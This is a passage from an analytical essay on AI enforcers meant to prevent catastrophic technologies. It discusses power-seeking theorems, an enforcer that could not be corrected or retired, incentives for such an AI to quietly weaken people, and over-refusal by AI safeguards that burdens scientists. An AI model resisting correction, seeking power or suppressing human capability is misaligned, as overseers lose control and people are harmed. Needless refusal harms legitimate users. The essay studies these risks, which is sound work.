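A growing enforcer would also be harder to correct. Even if the major powers agreed to amend or retire the night-watchman, nobody could force it to comply if its goals had gone wrong. Leaving science unrestricted under a night-watchman therefore means relying more and more on its good behaviour. A commenter on Neyman's proposal objected that a global monopoly on violence is "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and preferred to develop defensive technologies faster.

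### Inventions that nobody can list

Either kind of enforcer must also deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. A list of banned technologies written in 1932, the year before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, would probably have left out the atomic bomb. An enforcer that must prevent whatever turns out to be catastrophic has to judge inventions as they arrive.

Suppose people produce 1,000 significant inventions a year and the enforcer can examine 100 of them properly. It can let the other 900 through, expand its capacity tenfold, or limit people to 100 inventions a year in total. Because the enforcer doesn't know which field the danger will come from, it can't target that field, but it can slow invention in every field.

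Delay alone lowers the yearly risk but not the total risk. If one unexamined invention in 10,000 is catastrophic, letting through 900 a year carries a yearly risk of about 8.6 per cent. Letting through only 450 lowers this to 4.4 per cent, but if the rest follow later, the total risk is the same. The enforcer makes people safer only if it uses the extra time to examine more inventions or prepare defences, or if it blocks some inventions for good. A fixed term could make matters worse, since an enforcer judged only on its 200 years would benefit from putting a danger off until year 201.

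An enforcer that was capable enough could instead do the research before anyone else does, test what it found and release whatever was harmless. This would suit the night-watchman better than the Nanny, because the enforcer has to stay ahead as the science gets harder. People would keep getting new technology, but they would depend on the enforcer for it and might lose the habit of inventing.

### Theorems about seeking power

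The contest formula shows that a weaker population would be useful to an enforcer, but not that the enforcer would act on this. Researchers discuss a more general version of this question under the name "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things, such as resources and survival, are useful for so many goals that AIs with very different goals would pursue them.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early and influential case for this in 2008. Goertzel replies that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to an AI competing for survival with others of roughly equal power. The Nanny would have no equals unless somebody got past its defences or it met alien minds. But if the Nanny can do without more power only because it has no rivals, it has a good reason to stop rivals from appearing.

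Competition may not be necessary. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a single agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in them, and its actions can use up resources or produce more. It chooses the plan whose final result has the highest total value to it across all regions. If the agent is indifferent to a region, can exploit it without lasting loss, and can use the proceeds to do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan exploits that region. The same is true when the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most value it could lose from any change in the region.

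In their toy example, each region contains bits set to 0 or 1. The agent can "burn" a bit for energy and use that energy to switch a 0 to a 1 somewhere else. If the agent is indifferent to one region and there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all, or all but one, of that region's bits.

The theorem's condition resembles w, the weight that an enforcer gives to other people's losses in the earlier cost example. In both cases, the agent spares people only if its concern for them outweighs what it would gain. But the agent in the theorem gains by taking resources, whereas an enforcer would gain by making people less able to resist. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model treats other agents only crudely and assumes a perfect maximiser, which no real system could be.

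Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study an agent's own options instead. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward. A state's power is roughly the reward that the agent could go on to get from there by acting perfectly, averaged over many possible sets of rewards. For example, if the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state in which the agent is permanently shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

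The theorems concern choices where one action gives the agent all the options of another, possibly in different states, plus some extra ones. If any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, then under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other. Being shut down leaves a single option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results from perfect decision-makers to many imperfect ones, and shows that the tendency becomes more common as the power at stake increases.

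The idea that an agent that keeps its own options open will also tend to reduce other people's is a conjecture. Turner and colleagues suspect that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking agents disempower anyone else. They also caution that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

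### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises both sets of theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He points out that the designers choose how much the agent in the regional model cares about the region where people live. If it cares enough about that region, it will prefer to move resources there. The designers could also limit how much it values gains elsewhere, or give it moral rules that it may not trade away.

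Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses an example called Dreamland to argue against counting reward functions. Dreamland replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Because Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would behave this way, designers have an easy way to neutralise them. If they would not, because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

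Thorstad's broader objection is that an agent will not necessarily pursue something that is useful to it, let alone pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. As evidence that AI systems can weigh several aims, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused. This shows that the model could recognise the moral problem, but it is much weaker evidence of how a system would behave once it controlled the world's police robots.

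In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the original idea. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position expands that set in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility will almost certainly prefer it, whatever its goals, and will accept some risk to reach it. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it is often impossible to say which option gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. But Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An enforcer with worldwide surveillance and a robot army would be close to that position from the start.

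Much of this dispute is about AIs whose goals are unknown. An enforcer's task is known, and the contest formula explains why weakening people would help with it. The criticisms of the theorems therefore leave the capability-gap argument mostly intact, except for Thorstad's point that an agent may also care about other things. That point is weaker here than it is against predictions of human extinction. Thorstad argues that an AI with ordinary scruples would not permanently disempower humanity, but slowing laboratory automation is much milder, and a conscientious human regulator who feared an engineered plague might do the same.

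### Why an enforcer might want capable people

An enforcer may depend on the economy it would suppress. If people supply its chips, electricity and repairs, then lowering H also lowers E. If E falls in exact proportion to H, suppression does not help the enforcer, and if E falls faster, suppression leaves it worse off. This dependence would protect people well at first, but less as the enforcer acquired its own factories. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar conclusion about trade. Their agent cooperates only while cooperation brings in more than taking resources by force. They think it reasonable to expect trade to be easier than force as long as the machine is not much more powerful than all of humanity.

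A wide capability gap therefore has two opposing effects on the enforcer's incentive to weaken people. People threaten the enforcer less, so it gains little by weakening them, but it also needs them less, so it loses little by doing so.

Skilled people can also help with the policing. A biologist is more likely than a layperson to notice that a colleague's order makes no sense for the stated experiment. Another comment on Neyman's proposal mentions work on letting biology laboratories inspect one another by consent, to reassure each other that nobody is doing dangerous work. An enforcer that drove people out of biology would lose these observers along with the potential offenders. The same commenter adds that such inspections do little good if the dangerous thing is cheap and easy to make. An enforcer that could watch every laboratory itself would also have less use for informants.

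Suppression may provoke people who would otherwise have obeyed. Suppose H is the number of opponents multiplied by what each can do, and suppression halves what each can do but triples their number. H then rises from 1 to 1.5, and with E at 10 the chance of stopping an attempt falls from 0.990 to 0.978. Open repression is therefore a poor way to lower H unless the enforcer is strong enough to ignore the reaction. Quiet methods would provoke less of a reaction, because someone who never had the chance to study chemistry may not feel that an AI has taken anything away.

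A stronger enforcer may not always keep more options open by disempowering people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off some of an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. That loss matters much less to an enforcer whose only task is to prevent a weapon than to one that wants those interactions for the sake of its other goals.

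Finally, an enforcer does not have to seek the highest possible p. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss an agent that accepts any plan above a set threshold, an idea they trace to the economist Herbert Simon. They doubt that a threshold alone would make an agent safe, because the agent could meet it by building a second, more powerful AI that did maximise. With E fixed at 10, an enforcer satisfied with a 95 per cent chance of stopping each attempt could let H rise from 1 to about 2.3 before it had any reason to intervene. Once H passed 2.3, an enforcer that could not improve itself would again have to choose between failing at its task and holding people back.

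## How far dangerous technologies can be separated from useful ones

An enforcer can leave ordinary science alone only if something distinguishes dangerous projects from it. Separability, the degree to which an enforcer can block a dangerous technology without blocking useful ones, varies a great deal between technologies. Few people have an innocent reason to own weapons-grade uranium, but thousands of laboratories have legitimate reasons to order synthetic DNA. A decade before Goertzel proposed the AI Nanny, two technologists were arguing about how separable the newest technologies would be.

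### Whole fields or particular steps

Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, began the argument with an essay in Wired (2000). Joy feared genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves, and because knowledge alone might be enough for mass destruction, without the need to mine and refine a material like uranium. Joy saw relinquishment as the only realistic answer, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

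Joy contrasted genetics, nanotechnology and robotics with the nuclear technology of 1945. Nuclear technology divided reasonably well into civil and military uses, governments could keep weapons research inside national laboratories, and outsiders could detect radioactivity and test explosions. The newer technologies have no such division, because companies develop them for ordinary markets. Joy added that the last step towards an atomic bomb was large and hard, whereas a breakthrough to self-replication might come suddenly. If so, an AI that intervenes only at the last step may find nothing there to block, and the easiest prerequisites to block would be earlier ones, closer to general research.

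Joy thought that inspectors could verify such a ban, but that the difficulty would be directly proportional to how hard it was to tell forbidden activities from legitimate ones. He expected inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale and online as well as in laboratories. Companies would need new protection for their trade secrets before they admitted inspectors, and scientists would have to report colleagues even if doing so caused them serious personal harm. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons and by the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. These are weak precedents for what he wanted, because they covered only weapons and left microbiology and chemistry alone.

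Kurzweil shared most of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy of abandoning broad areas of technology. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that anyone could hardly give up nanotechnology, because it is the result of a general trend towards smaller components, pursued by many unconnected projects with different aims. He also argued that abandoning broad areas would push them underground, where the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. It would also mean, he wrote, telling millions of cancer patients that nobody would develop bioengineered treatments because someone might one day misuse the same techniques.

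Kurzweil illustrates how closely technology's benefits and risks are tied together by quoting Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who argued that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones. Kaczynski's example is modern medicine, which needs progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, as well as a rich economy to pay for the equipment. Kurzweil accepts this description but not Kaczynski's conclusion that we should renounce technology altogether. The description also does not show that every dangerous technology is inseparable from useful ones, because medicine can need most of the technological system without needing every part of it. Hospitals depend on organic chemistry, for example, but do not need the nerve gas that chemistry also makes possible.

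Kurzweil's alternative is "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, that engineers should not build physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another example is a ban on self-copying devices that carry their own instructions. In what the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle calls the "broadcast architecture", each device would have to get its instructions from a secure central server, which would guard against unwanted copying.

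These rules separate danger from benefit well because they forbid a property that useful products don't need. A machine that assembles medicines in a factory doesn't have to reproduce in a forest. The same approach fails in biology, at least for now, because every living thing carries its own instructions. Kurzweil concedes that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology, though he expects engineers to eventually replace DNA with something controllable. His best examples are therefore machines that nobody had built, so their designers could still choose the safer version, but Joy's worry was most serious for organisms that already exist.

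Biologists once tried something close to fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up only the dangerous parts of a technology. In the mid-1970s they paused certain gene-splicing experiments for some months, met at Asilomar in California, and agreed on containment measures and on experiments that nobody should do. Gene-splicing continued and was later used to make human insulin. But the people who had to comply were a fairly small group of scientists, most of whom wanted the rules to work, while an enforcer has to deal with people who don't.

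Other critics attacked Joy's proposal as impractical. The futurist Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic. Goertzel similarly argues that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see a great opportunity rather than an example to follow. He thinks Kurzweil's position also faces the problem of enforcement, and quotes Kurzweil's admission that the most challenging issue is "the granularity of relinquishment that is both feasible and desirable". Kurzweil thought that people could resolve this issue, but Goertzel doubts that they can without some form of AI Nanny.

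Joy's rule about verification suggests why it is so hard to settle how narrow a ban should be. A broad ban is easier to check. If all nanotechnology is illegal, an inspector only has to find the laboratory, but if only one kind of device is illegal, the inspector has to understand what the laboratory is making. But a broad ban also creates far more offenders, with better reasons to offend. An enforcer that is good at finding laboratories but poor at understanding their work would tend to favour broad bans. An AI that could follow the science in every laboratory would have less need for them, which is the strongest reason to think Goertzel's machine might make narrow bans workable.

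### Uranium, DNA and chips

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium come closest to being a chokepoint. Every nuclear bomb so far has needed kilograms of one or the other, and few harmless activities need weapons-grade material. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to only a few per cent. Some research reactors and makers of medical isotopes have used highly enriched uranium, but many of them have switched to less enriched uranium. Governments can therefore withhold weapons-grade material from nearly everybody without doing much damage.

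Nuclear controls have worked fairly well. Bostrom notes that more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group had ever had one. He partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts. Controls have worked much better against private groups than against states, which can mine their own ore and build their own enrichment plants. Laser enrichment could weaken these controls.

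It is harder to say how much controls on uranium have held back harmless industry. Nuclear power is clearly less widely used than it might have been. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks it plausible that public opposition stopped or long delayed some nuclear technologies with large commercial potential. It did this without a direct ban, by making development so expensive that engineers explored far fewer designs than they might have. This suppressed work across the industry, but opponents of nuclear power worried about accidents and waste at least as much as about bombs, so most of the loss probably didn't come from keeping uranium away from bomb-makers.

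Synthetic DNA is the nearest thing to enriched uranium for engineered pathogens, but the two are not equivalent because nearly all orders for synthetic DNA are harmless. Laboratories use it to study cancer, improve crops and design diagnostic tests. Bostrom would have a few closely monitored companies supply it, and he advises researchers to think twice before they speed up the development of synthesis machines. Having only a few suppliers would make orders easier to monitor, but the suppliers could not withhold DNA in the way that governments withhold plutonium. They would have to pick out the dangerous orders, which gets harder the more those orders resemble ordinary ones.

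Such a system would miss machines laboratories already own, sequences not yet known to be dangerous, and pathogens that occur in nature. It would also burden every customer. A university that now makes short pieces of DNA itself would have to wait for a delivery, and a company would have to show an outside supplier what it was working on before filing for a patent. Laboratories in countries the suppliers distrusted would probably suffer most, and some of those countries have the worst disease outbreaks.

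Bostrom suggests background checks on laboratory staff as a lighter measure for the first few years of a dangerous technique, when perhaps only specialists in one type of laboratory can use it. The checks would affect hundreds or thousands of people rather than everyone who orders DNA, but they would stop being useful once the technique became easy enough for others. Bostrom sees them as a way to gain time for something more lasting.

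The bottleneck in producing advanced AI chips is the equipment that makes them. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced photolithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict sales to China, and Nielsen reports that similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. People in chipmaking told Nielsen that ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and Nielsen guesses that a rival might need well over a decade. Several people confidently gave Nielsen differing explanations for the monopoly, so an enforcer could hardly count on finding a similar monopoly in another industry.

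Very few firms can make chipmaking machines, but a great many people use the chips. The same machines print chips for phones and laptops, so an enforcer that seized them would hold back much of modern electronics. Chips built for AI are a narrower target, but hospitals and drug companies use those too, and a control on new chips doesn't affect the ones already in service. The danger depends on what each chip is doing, and a chip training a forbidden system looks from the outside like one analysing X-rays.

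Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want an international ban on superintelligence, argue that better ways of verifying what chips are used for would let more kinds of AI work continue. They make this argument in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They also suggest building off-switches into AI chips and drawing up emergency shutdown procedures for large data centres, as nuclear reactors have, though they do not expect this to solve the problem alone. If they are right about verification, better instruments might make it possible to separate a technology's dangerous uses from its useful ones where nobody can do so today.

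Without such instruments, legislators may target something visible. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The halt would be simple to enforce because building sites are easy to find. But it would stop data centres intended for medical research as well as those intended for training the most powerful models, and it would not close the data centres that already train such models.

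### How a narrow ban widens

Yudkowsky and Soares say their proposed ban is narrow. Most people would hardly notice it, they argue, because they do not own dozens of top-grade AI chips. Existing chatbots and self-driving cars could stay, and medical AI could be exempt if it had adequate oversight and did not become dangerously general. They are not hostile to technology in general, and believe that the United States regulates medicines, housing and nuclear power too heavily. In their view, the Food and Drug Administration's delays in approving medicines kill far more people than its caution saves. They suggest that people who worry that a ban on advanced AI would slow the world down should let others build more nuclear power stations and let biochemists do more experiments, though not on deadly viruses.

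*Why a research ban?* argues for banning research into more efficient AI algorithms. It explains that a single 2017 paper described an algorithm that made it practical to train useful language models on specialised commercial hardware. Further breakthroughs might make powerful AI trainable on ordinary consumer hardware. Measures to prevent superintelligence would then have to become onerous, and would still fail sooner.

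To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that training a forbidden system takes 100,000 specialised chips and that inspectors can watch every site with at least 1,000. The table compares a world in which better algorithms halve the required number of chips every year with one in which a research ban slows the halving to once every four years.

| Years from now | Chips needed, halving every year | Chips needed, halving every four years |
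|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 42,000 |
| 10 | 98 | 17,700 |
| 15 | 3 | 7,400 |
| 20 | fewer than 1 | 3,125 |

A project can slip below the inspectors' threshold in less than seven years without the research ban, but needs almost 27 with it. Faster chips, which the table leaves out, would shorten both periods. Once the threshold is too high, the enforcer has to watch sites with 100 chips, then ten, and finally everyone who owns a good computer. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore say that restricting one kind of research now keeps the hardware ban narrow for longer and helps avoid policing everybody's computers later.

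Efficiency research is hard to restrict because nearly everyone who works with AI benefits from it. An algorithm that cuts the cost of training a forbidden system may do the same for a medical one, and a hospital's research group may have developed it. Exempting medical products does not settle whether the group may publish its method. If the enforcer forbids publication, it has a similar reason to examine the statistics and numerical mathematics behind the next such method. Each extension of the ban follows from the same reasoning, but has a weaker link to superintelligence and affects more harmless people.

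Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, so they would ban sharing the research instead. They estimate that making publication illegal would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations. They would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies, who would pursue underground networks as seriously as people who enrich uranium in a garage. This might be enough for a human government, because outlawed researchers would have little money and few colleagues. An AI enforcer instructed to prevent every breakthrough might go further. If 100,000 people were able to do the research, 100 would remain undeterred, and the AI could reduce that number by ensuring that fewer people learned the mathematics.

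The wording of a ban can also widen its scope. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, not yet law, to outlaw superintelligent AI. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that somebody could easily modify to do so, and systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.

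Critics have focused on another part of the bill, its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines this as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, lists six such traits, and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw the systems that the leading companies are developing now.

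The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A laboratory unsure whether its model had one of the traits might drop the project to be safe, so the ban could discourage more work than it forbids.

Some rule about precursors is hard to avoid, however. A ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late to enforce, and AI that automates AI research is a plausible last step before one. But the phrase "could lead to" is too broad, because mathematics, electricity and engineering schools are all prerequisites for superintelligence and so could all lead to it. American courts would presumably refuse to read the clause that way, and the list of six traits narrows it further. An enforcer that had the same phrase in its instructions and answered to no court would have permission for broad suppression. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill"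 that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. That might cover much less, though Reason points out that the existing bill uses the term once and never defines it.

A ban on a dangerous technology doesn't have to extend to the science behind it. Physics departments stayed open under nuclear controls because it was enough to withhold the few kilograms of fissile material a bomb needs. An enforcer comes under pressure to widen a ban when people can make the dangerous technology without the controlled item, or when too many people can get that item.

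### Mapping technologies in advance

An enforcer that knew in advance which technologies were dangerous could keep its bans narrow. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes finding them by mapping possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, where players must acquire one invention before the next becomes available. His proposal builds on Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where the black balls are dangerous technologies. Bostrom treats invention as close to random, so his remedies mostly apply after a dangerous technology has been invented. Ćirković would rather identify such technologies beforehand and avoid developing them.

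Ćirković uses the example of a broken-down car to answer the charge that nobody could understand such a large system. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, and its owner may have no idea which has failed. The owner does not need to replace every part or pay the manufacturer to monitor them all, because a good mechanic has a rough mental map of which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail. Ćirković thinks technology must always be mappable in this way, because engineers develop, test and improve everything in steps they can explain, and usually build on existing technologies. For inventions still out of reach, he looks to exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics allows and what human scientists could plausibly build one day.

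Researchers have partial methods for mapping the links between technologies. They have searched patents, surveyed experts, and combined the evidence into rankings, using formulas that allow for vague or conflicting criteria. One of the cases Ćirković cites applied this kind of ranking to the aerospace industry. He concedes that these methods are far from producing a comprehensive map, and expects computer models to do more of the work. An AI enforcer would presumably be much better at this mapping than people are.

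Ćirković considers the objection that the space of possible technologies is too complex to map. An invention that nobody has predicted is probably only weakly connected to existing knowledge, and some threats may work through society, for example by distorting public debate, which is harder to model than an explosion. He replies with examples of people who wrongly declared something impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that these cases don't show the problem can be solved, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. That seems fair for research funding, since even a partial map would be useful, but an enforcer should have to meet a higher standard before closing a field based on the map.

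The history of the atomic bomb gives mixed support to the idea of mapping dangerous technologies in advance. H. G. Wells described nuclear warfare in a 1914 novel, and Ćirković notes that the book inspired Szilard, who conceived of the chain reaction 19 years later. An imaginative person could therefore have identified the bomb as a danger long before anyone knew how to build it. But enforcement would depend most on whether a bomb needed rare metal or only the glass and batteries of Bostrom's thought experiment, and physicists learned that by doing nuclear physics. Identifying a danger may take much less knowledge than finding its chokepoint, and the research that finds the chokepoint may be the research that an enforcer would like to prevent.

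Publishing a detailed map of dangerous technologies would be dangerous because it would show people where to look. Szilard faced the same problem when he could not explain to his colleagues what they should avoid without revealing it. The mapmakers would have to keep the most important parts secret, so outsiders could not check whether an area of research marked as dangerous really was.

Even with a complete map of technologies, people would disagree about which ones are dangerous. Nielsen examines the advice to develop defensive technologies before offensive ones, which sounds simple, and finds that informed people disagree about which inventions are defensive. A missile shield protects the country that has it, but it might also make that country more willing to strike first. Brain–computer interfaces could help people keep up with advanced AI, or give companies and governments a way to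 control their users. Geoengineering might limit climate change or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Vaccines seem to be the clearest case of a defensive technology, and Nielsen thinks they are defensive on balance, but an attacker whose own side was vaccinated could release a disease more freely.

Opinions about which technologies are dangerous also change with the fears of the time. Nielsen notes that in 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it would help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. An enforcer built on that advice would have sped up the development of superintelligence, which it would now have to stop under most of these proposals. Nielsen recommends that people with different backgrounds independently assess each line of research, and do so regularly. For an enforcer, this would mean treating its judgments about which technologies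 are dangerous as provisional and choosing bans that it could later lift.

Ćirković adds that a map may show where it is fairly safe to go, but nobody can be sure of getting there. He argues that cheap nuclear power was achievable, and that only unwise political and cultural decisions in the 1970s and 1980s kept it from wide use. An AI that banned one technology because the map showed a safer alternative could leave people with neither.

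### What AI safeguards cost harmless users

AI developers already try to separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge, for example by removing dangerous text from a language model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues used automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats, then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). The filtered models did far worse on questions chosen to stand in for dangerous biological knowledge, and further training on such material restored that knowledge only with difficulty. The researchers observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

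This is good evidence that one body of dangerous knowledge can be separated from most of what a general-purpose model knows. But the result concerns unrelated abilities, so it doesn't show how much the filter hinders a virologist. A model can keep all its general knowledge and still become less useful for vaccine research, which draws on some of the same facts as building a weapon. The models were also small by current standards, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from what remained.

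The other common method is to let the model learn and then block particular exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, with chemical and biological weapons as a main concern. An early version refused far too many harmless requests. The improved version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24 per cent. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reports that a redesigned system refused only 0.05 per cent of real traffic and needed far less computing than the kind of checker used for comparison.

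These burdens are tiny for most users, but the averages are a much poorer guide to the burden on scientists, because most people never ask an AI about pathogens. If one request in 200 concerned biology and all the wrongly refused requests were among these, an average of 0.38 per cent would mean that the system refused 76 per cent of biology requests, and 0.05 per cent would mean 10 per cent. The real figures for biologists are probably lower, since some refused requests are not about biology and some refusals are correct. But a safeguard with a very low overall refusal rate could still be a serious nuisance to one profession. Developers could reduce the burden by exempting vetted laboratories, though this again depends on being able to identify who is asking.

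The problem is worse when offenders are rare. If an enforcer judged a million laboratory orders, one of which belonged to a weapons project, an error rate of 0.05 per cent would lead it to stop about 500 harmless orders, and a rate of 0.38 per cent about 3,800. Those mistakes could be acceptable to prevent a plague if each one meant a phone call and a day's delay. They would do much more harm if the enforcer confiscated equipment or closed laboratories.

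These measurements apply only partly to an enforcer. A developer can train a new model without dangerous texts, but an enforcer has to deal with people who have already read them. To copy the filtering experiment, it would have to remove the material from libraries and courses and wait a generation. Bostrom regards censorship as a stopgap at best, because people can rediscover what they have lost. Refusals are a closer parallel, since an enforcer would also have to decide case by case. But a chemist whom one AI model turns away can consult a colleague, a textbook or another company's model, and would have no such alternative if a worldwide enforcer refused.

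Anthropic had a commercial reason to lower its refusal rate, because customers who are refused for no good reason complain or leave. An AI that enforces bans has no customers to lose. If it gave no weight to other people's losses, it would set its filters as strictly as it could, even though they were accurate enough for narrow enforcement.

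## What happened when states restricted whole economies to prevent weapons

Governments have sometimes restricted a whole country's industry or imports to keep it from making weapons. The Allies did this in Germany after the Second World War, and the United Nations did it in Iraq from 1990 to 2003. An American committee proposed a narrower scheme to control atomic weapons in 1946, but governments never put it into effect. These cases give some evidence about whether broad suppression is cheap, whether it works, and how long enforcers keep it up.

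### Plans to turn Germany into farmland

The Allies wanted to stop Germany from ever starting another war. In September 1944, the US Treasury under Henry Morgenthau drafted a programme to do this, which appears in Teaching American History's *Documents on Plans for Postwar Germany* (1944). Under it, the Allies would destroy the whole arms industry, along with the parts of supporting industries that had "no other justification". That alone would have been close to targeted interdiction, but the Treasury also wanted to break up the country and put the Ruhr, its industrial heartland, under an international body that would discourage new investment.

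The proposal grew harsher within days. Harry White, the official who explained it to other departments, described a more extreme version than the written one. At a cabinet committee meeting on 5 September, some members wanted to turn the Ruhr and the Saar, another coal and steel region, into farmland. A paper in the State Department's published records argued that Germany had to lose its chemical, metallurgical and electrical industries for the Allies to be reasonably sure it could not make war for a generation.

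Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was "utterly opposed". He pointed out that Germany had been the largest supplier to ten European countries, and that its trade supported about thirty million more people than its soil could feed. He would have accepted controls on the Ruhr, a trusteeship, or even a transfer of ownership. But he thought holding Germans at subsistence level would cause resentment that far outweighed any gain in security, and that economic oppression tended "to breed war".

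The Allies never carried out the farmland plan, but some of the thinking behind it survived in JCS 1067, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff's order to their commander in Germany. The order, *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (April 1945, in German History in Documents and Images), told him to take no steps to rehabilitate Germany's economy except as the occupation's aims required, which included preventing starvation and dangerous unrest. He also could not support a higher standard of living than that of any neighbouring Allied country.

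In the May version, in CVCE's *Directive to the Commander-in-Chief of the United States Forces of Occupation*, the Joint Chiefs wanted the Allies to halt all research at first and close every laboratory not needed for public health. Scientists could resume a project only after an investigation showed it would "in no way" contribute to war potential. Few projects in physics or chemistry could have passed that test. The Allies would also seize factories that made banned goods such as aluminium and synthetic rubber. They would destroy any specialised plant they did not take as reparations, including in doubtful cases.

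### The production ceilings of 1946

In March 1946 the four occupying powers (the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union) agreed on how much industry Germany could keep. They banned 14 kinds of product, including seagoing ships, aircraft, magnesium and radio transmitters, though factories could go on making a few of these until Germany could pay for imports. They also set ceilings for many other industries, to apply from 1949. The table takes a few examples from the full list in *A year of Potsdam*, published by the American military government, OMGUS (RM stands for reichsmarks).

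| Product | Before the war | Planned for 1949 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tools | RM 645 million | RM 74 million | 11% |
| Private cars | 245,000 | 40,000 | 16% |
| Steel | 19.2 million tons | 7.5 million tons of capacity | 39% |
| Basic chemicals | RM 920 million | RM 368 million | 40% |
| Cement | 11.7 million tons | 8.0 million tons | 68% |
| Medicines | RM 413 million | RM 332 million | 80% |

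The Allies expected these limits to leave German industry as a whole at 50 to 55 per cent of its 1938 level. They did not restrict furniture, glass, pottery or bicycles. Manufacturers could build any number of motorcycles with engines under 60 cubic centimetres, but only 10,000 a year with engines between 60 and 250 cubic centimetres, and none with larger engines.

The most important limit, on steel, came from bargaining, and nobody could have derived it from an army's needs alone. Germany could keep 7.5 million tons of steel capacity but use only 5.8 million a year without special permission. According to Time, the Soviet Union had wanted 3 million tons and Britain 12 million. If experts on the same side differ fourfold on how much steel is safe, an AI told to prevent "war potential" could justify almost any figure.

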